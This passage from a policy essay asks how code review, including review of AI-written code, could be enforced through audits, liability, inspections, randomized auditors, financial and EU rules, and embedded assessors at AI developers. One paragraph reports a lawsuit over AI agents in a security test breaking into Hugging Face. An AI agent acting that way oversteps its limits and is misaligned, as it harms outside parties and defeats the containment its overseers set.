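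4. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important question, at least one person must have an adequate answer.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team can show that it understands it.

If the meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed the audit, so a team gains nothing by being too busy to meet. The hold remains during an appeal. A whole unit can lose its permission to release after repeated failures. But the audit is not supposed to affect anyone's performance review, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

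The standard requires the team to explain its design, code and decisions, but not why a trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field knows. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, not only afterward.

Nobody has tried these audits at an AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the company's work deserved to fail. The pilot would not stop any releases. It would mainly test whether the process is practical and whether auditors agree on their ratings, with a goal of 90% agreement.

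A pilot that found no problems would be hard to interpret. As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, the staff might understand their work well, or the audits might be bad at detecting when they don't.

They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 52 hours per audit, excluding the time staff would spend training the auditors and giving them access to internal systems. At $100 an hour, roughly the rate for the $200,000 developers in the earlier example, the pilot would cost $115,000. People qualified to question leading AI researchers would cost much more, but even at $500 an hour the total would be $575,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

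The more serious drawback is that the audits take up the time of scarce experts. In the same 1,150 hours, they could do 2,300 half-hour reviews, enough to cover about a ninth of the changes made in three months at the company with the doubling target. The audits make sense only if they influence work that the auditors never look at. That is plausible, since any team could be audited next and would have a reason to keep up with its own code. But it is unproven, so a pilot should compare what people do before and after the audits begin.

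An auditor who relies on an AI developer for income or access may hesitate to fail the developer's most important project. Boeing employees felt similar pressure when they acted for the FAA. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that developers should not choose their own auditors and that a separate board should oversee the auditors' work.

The expense seems reasonable enough to justify a trial at an AI developer whose unread code may shape its next model. The full process would be excessive for most other companies, and Bodkin and colleagues leave designing a version for ordinary software to later research. The online shop could try something much smaller. Once a week, a colleague from another team could pick a recently merged change at random and ask its author to explain, without the AI assistant, what it does and why.

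## Liability, regulation and outside inspection

A company designs its internal controls mainly to protect itself. It may bear only a small part of the loss when its software harms customers or strangers, so it can run those controls well and still check its software too little. A government can make the company pay for the harm, require certain checks, and send inspectors to see whether the company does them.

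### How liability changes the decision

Suppose a company that sells checkout software is deciding whether a person should review a change. The review takes half an hour and costs $50. Skipping it adds a 0.5% chance of a defect that would cost the vendor $4,000 to repair and cost the shops that use the software $36,000 in lost sales. If *q* is the share of the shops' losses that the vendor expects to pay, then:

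vendor's expected loss = 0.005 × ($4,000 + *q* × $36,000)

Without liability, *q* is zero and the vendor's expected loss is $20, so it gains $30 by skipping the review. But the total expected loss is $200, four times the cost of the review. If the vendor has to pay the shops' losses in full, it faces all $200 and will review the change. Partial liability can be enough, since the review pays for itself once the vendor expects to bear more than a sixth of the shops' losses.

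A vendor that is fully liable for defects would still skip some reviews. Suppose that reviewing a help page costs $50 and that skipping the review adds only a 0.05% chance of a defect that costs $40,000 in total. The expected loss from skipping is $20, which is less than the cost of the review.

Liability can also influence a manager who expects to see only 30% of defects before moving on. Under full liability, that manager's expected loss is $60, so the review still looks worthwhile. If the vendor expects to pay only half of the shops' losses, the manager's expected loss falls to $33 and the manager will skip the review.

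Under strict liability, the vendor pays for the harm however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence can work just as well in this example if courts consider it careless to skip a $50 review that prevents a $200 expected loss. It works less well if courts only compare the vendor with its competitors. Once most vendors let an AI reviewer approve such changes, a vendor that does the same could meet the standard however many faults get through.

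### Disclaimers, proof and insurance

Several things can bring the vendor's expected loss back below the $50 cost of the review:

| Situation | Vendor's average cost per defect | Expected loss from skipping review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $40,000 | $200 | Review |
| Contract caps damages at $5,000 | $9,000 | $45 | Skip |
| Shops can prove the cause one time in ten | $7,600 | $38 | Skip |
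| Insurer pays all damages for a fixed premium | $4,000 | $20 | Skip |
| Insurer pays only damages above $10,000 | $14,000 | $70 | Review |

Software contracts often cap damages or disclaim them altogether. This can be fair, because a vendor that charges $50 a month cannot promise to cover every lost sale, and some shops prefer the lower price. But a shop can only judge the bargain if it knows how risky the software is, and it usually doesn't. People whose data the vendor holds may also have had no say in the contract.

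Proof is difficult because software failures often have several causes. The shop may use programs from a dozen vendors, and the faulty change may be months old. In a negligence case, the shop would also have to show that more care would have prevented the loss. Even TSB's regulator, which had access to the bank's records, could say only that the missing test might have found some of the faults.

If one claim in ten succeeds, a court could in theory restore the incentive by awarding ten times the loss. But an award of $360,000 could bankrupt a small vendor. A company with $100,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $10 million claim than from a $100,000 one, so raising damages above $100,000 would not make it more careful.

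Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but it also gives the vendor less reason to take care. In the last row of the table, the vendor pays the first $10,000 of damages itself, which keeps the review worthwhile. An insurer could also charge vendors less if people review their risky changes, though it would then have to inspect the vendors' records.

### Evidence from medical malpractice

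Medicine provides unusually good evidence on whether liability leads to more careful work, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, studied two kinds of change. Some states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering, which reduced the cost of being sued. Others began judging doctors by a national standard instead of local custom, which raised the standard in states where care had been worse than average.

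Frakes and Jena's 2014 working paper gives the following estimates, adjusted for other differences between the states. A fall in any measure is an improvement.

| Measure | After a cap on damages | After a higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −3.8% | −9.0% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −1.0% | −22.3% |
| Injuries to mothers during childbirth | 0.0% | −28.6% |
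| Preventable complications of childbirth | +4.2% | −42.0% |

The caps had no statistically significant effects. If the threat of large damages had kept doctors careful, care should have become noticeably worse when states capped damages. Frakes and Jena suggest that damages made little difference because the profession set its own standard. A doctor who followed local custom had little to fear from the courts, whatever the size of the awards.

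Care improved in states where the standard rose. It mostly did not get worse in states that had started above the national average, even though the new rule arguably allowed worse care there. One possible reason is that doctors learned from the new standard what good care involved, in which case information may have mattered more than fear of lawsuits.

The estimates for higher standards depend on a fairly small number of states. According to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014), eleven states adopted national standards between 1980 and 1988 and three more in the 1990s, and only some of them began below average on any given measure. The estimates also depend on the method, with avoidable admissions falling by 22% with the adjustments and 47% without them. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

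*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between liability risk and the quality of care. Of the 20 studies of patient deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no evidence of a link and the other five found limited evidence. But Zabinski and Black found that patient safety generally fell in five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*. Damages may therefore have some effect on patient safety that many studies are too imprecise to detect.

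For code review, this evidence suggests that the standard of care may matter more than the size of the damages. A rule that someone other than the author must approve changes to payment code would give firms a clear requirement. If the standard is based on common practice, larger damages might change little, especially while firms are moving toward less human review. The comparison is imperfect, since doctors treat individual patients and follow long-established professional norms, while software engineers mostly do neither.

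### When liability drives suppliers away

Too much liability can stop companies from supplying useful products. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its product. Many patients then sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Suppliers of silicone faced similar lawsuits after a maker of breast implants went bankrupt.

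Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that implants accounted for only a small part of suppliers' sales, so many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers after the lawsuits. Patenting of implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices, even excluding the two kinds of implant involved in the lawsuits. American implant makers cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This is evidence that the loss of materials, and not just a fall in patients' demand, contributed to the decline.

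In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the benefits of fewer implant failures, so the figure does not show that the lawsuits did more harm than good.

Like DuPont, a company that develops AI models sells to many industries and has far more money than most of its customers. If a small software firm goes bankrupt after its AI-generated code injures people, the victims may sue the company whose model wrote the code. That company might improve its model or ban its use in medical software. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen.

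Lawmakers could copy the 1998 exemption and make only the firm that merges the code liable. That firm is usually best placed to decide how much review a change needs. But a model that writes the code influences the design much more than a polymer does, so a complete exemption for its developer would be harder to justify.

The implant case is also not typical. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which higher liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because it encourages companies to look for safer designs. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that medical device companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where lawsuits occurred, but found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

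### Inspecting before anyone is harmed

An inspector can notice a missing check before anyone suffers a loss, while a lawsuit can begin only afterward. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly chosen for a state safety inspection with 409 similar, uninspected workplaces. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% (plausible range about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

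The state chose the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it drew from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate in its review of the study. It accepted that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

A larger study of federal inspections used a true lottery among 13,251 workplaces, most with unusually high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The estimates may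 differ partly because inspectors eventually visited about a quarter of the workplaces that weren't chosen, so simply comparing the two groups understates the benefit of an inspection.

Inspections therefore seem to help, but probably only modestly. They are also cheap for the government. Each federal inspection cost about $3,400 and, on these estimates, prevented 0.8 to 2.4 serious injuries. That is $1,400 to $4,250 per injury, not counting employers' spending on safety. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it was likely to do the most good.

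Anyone who tried inspections with software would have to measure success carefully. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often make employers keep fuller injury records, so an inspection can appear to increase injuries. His team avoided this problem by using insurance claims. A software company might also log more failures after an inspection, which would not by itself show that its code had become worse.

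Code review is also harder to inspect than a factory. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard or that nobody approved a change, but will have much more trouble telling whether a reviewer who approved a change only skimmed the code.

### Auditors the company cannot choose

An inspection is only useful if the inspector reports honestly. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row and the state could withdraw a dishonest auditor's license.

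*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system had largely failed. In about 29% of audits, auditors falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to carry out properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

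The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then tried a different system at about half of 473 plants:

- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
- A second team repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

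Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them worked under both the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly only under the new one. This is strong evidence that the system mattered more than the auditors' character. Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues report that Gujarat officially adopted the reform in January 2015.

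Remeasuring a fifth of the readings can be enough to make cheating risky. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If a team audited 15 plants and falsified one reading at each, and each reading had a 20% chance of being remeasured, the chance that at least one false reading would be remeasured is 96% (1 − 0.8^15).

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. The regulator was also willing to act, and nearly 10% of the plants had temporarily lost their water or electricity in the previous year because of violations. Honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had had the power to respond to them.

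### Financial rules that reach software changes

Financial regulators can already punish a company for poor control of its software. In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges to have controls designed to stop erroneous orders. They must document those controls and review them regularly, and each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the broker complies. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken the rule partly because it lacked adequate controls over deploying new code, and that its chief executive's 2012 certification was defective.

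The rule therefore covers a firm's practices as well as the results, although it does not specifically require code review. The case against Knight was the first under the rule. According to the SEC, Knight had to hire an independent consultant as well as pay the $12 million penalty.

The penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost. Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake and still had no second person checking the servers, so a larger fine might not have helped. Liability cannot make a company weigh a risk it hasn't noticed. The duty to review controls every year may be more useful, because it gives someone a reason to look for missing ones.

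The market access rule is still in force. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes a June proposal to amend it, but the change appears only to remove references to another rule that the SEC wants to abolish.

British regulators went further by punishing an individual as well as a company. The Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million over how the bank had managed and tested its move to new computer systems. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the bank's technology supplier properly.

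That fine came five years after the failure. A penalty that can still apply after managers leave directly addresses the problem of defects that surface late. However, it depends on a legal regime that makes named senior managers at financial firms responsible for particular areas, and most software companies have no equivalent.

Rules written for older technology may also leave out AI. American bank regulators publish guidance on how banks should test and monitor their statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that lets an AI model approve code changes therefore cannot use this guidance to decide how to test the model. The bank must still meet its other duties, including managing its technology safely.

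### Two European laws

Two European Union laws will soon affect a much wider range of software.

| | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Reporting duties began on September 11, 2026; most others begin on December 11, 2027 |
| Harm or risk covered | Injury, and damage to private property or personal files | Weak security in software and connected devices |
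| Consequence for the company | Compensation, even if it was careful | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Does it reach review practice? | Mostly results | Yes, for security |

The directive makes clear that software is a product, so someone injured by a faulty medical app can claim compensation without proving negligence. It also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to the injured person. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

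But the directive compensates only individuals, and it does not cover purely financial losses. Under it, the checkout vendor in the earlier example would owe the shops nothing for lost sales. A shopper who paid too much tax on a gift card could not claim either, but someone might be able to claim if a faulty update deleted their family photos.

Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its review records. This might encourage firms to keep proof of careful review. It could also discourage written comments, because one such as "I'm not sure this is safe" would look bad in court, while an approval without comments would give the claimant little to quote. Nobody can know yet which effect will be stronger.

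The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating review itself, because it will require manufacturers to test and review the security of their products regularly. It does not require a person to read each change, so an AI reviewer might satisfy much of the requirement. For most products, manufacturers can assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. The act also barely addresses faults that do not affect security, and it excludes many services that run only on a company's own servers.

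Since September, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This duty concerns outcomes rather than review practices, but the reports could eventually help researchers compare companies that review their code differently.

### A lawsuit and resident assessors at AI developers

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents in one of the company's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Its allegations concern how OpenAI contained its agents, not how its engineers review code.

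The case could still affect review if it leads a court to decide what counts as adequate care in AI development. The malpractice evidence suggests that a standard stricter than current industry practice would have more effect than a large award under a standard that follows current practice. A settlement might leave that question undecided.

AI developers have also begun to let outsiders observe their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organizations, including METR, that will each work within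 an agreed scope. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Early results show the value and limits of this access. In November, METR said that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An assessor afraid of losing its access might have kept quiet. But in METR's own assessment of that speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to judge.

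The AI companies' assessors are only partly like bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot choose or send away. The companies agreed to admit the assessors and could presumably let the agreements lapse. The assessors' main power is to publish what they find, whereas Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down.

These assessors could examine code review if their agreements allow it. With access similar to an employee's, they could compare approvals with the code changes and ask engineers what they had understood. Existing standards do not require this. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that its audits check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, does not require access to a company's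 code or to the people who develop its models.

Bodkin and colleagues also cite a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for governments to license private organizations that would check whether AI developers follow the rules. Gujarat's experience suggests that a license would not be enough, since its auditors were licensed when they reported false measurements. A government that adopted the proposal could assign the organizations to developers at random and pay them from a common fund. It could then have a second team repeat a fifth of the checks, including some of the interviews with engineers about code they had approved.
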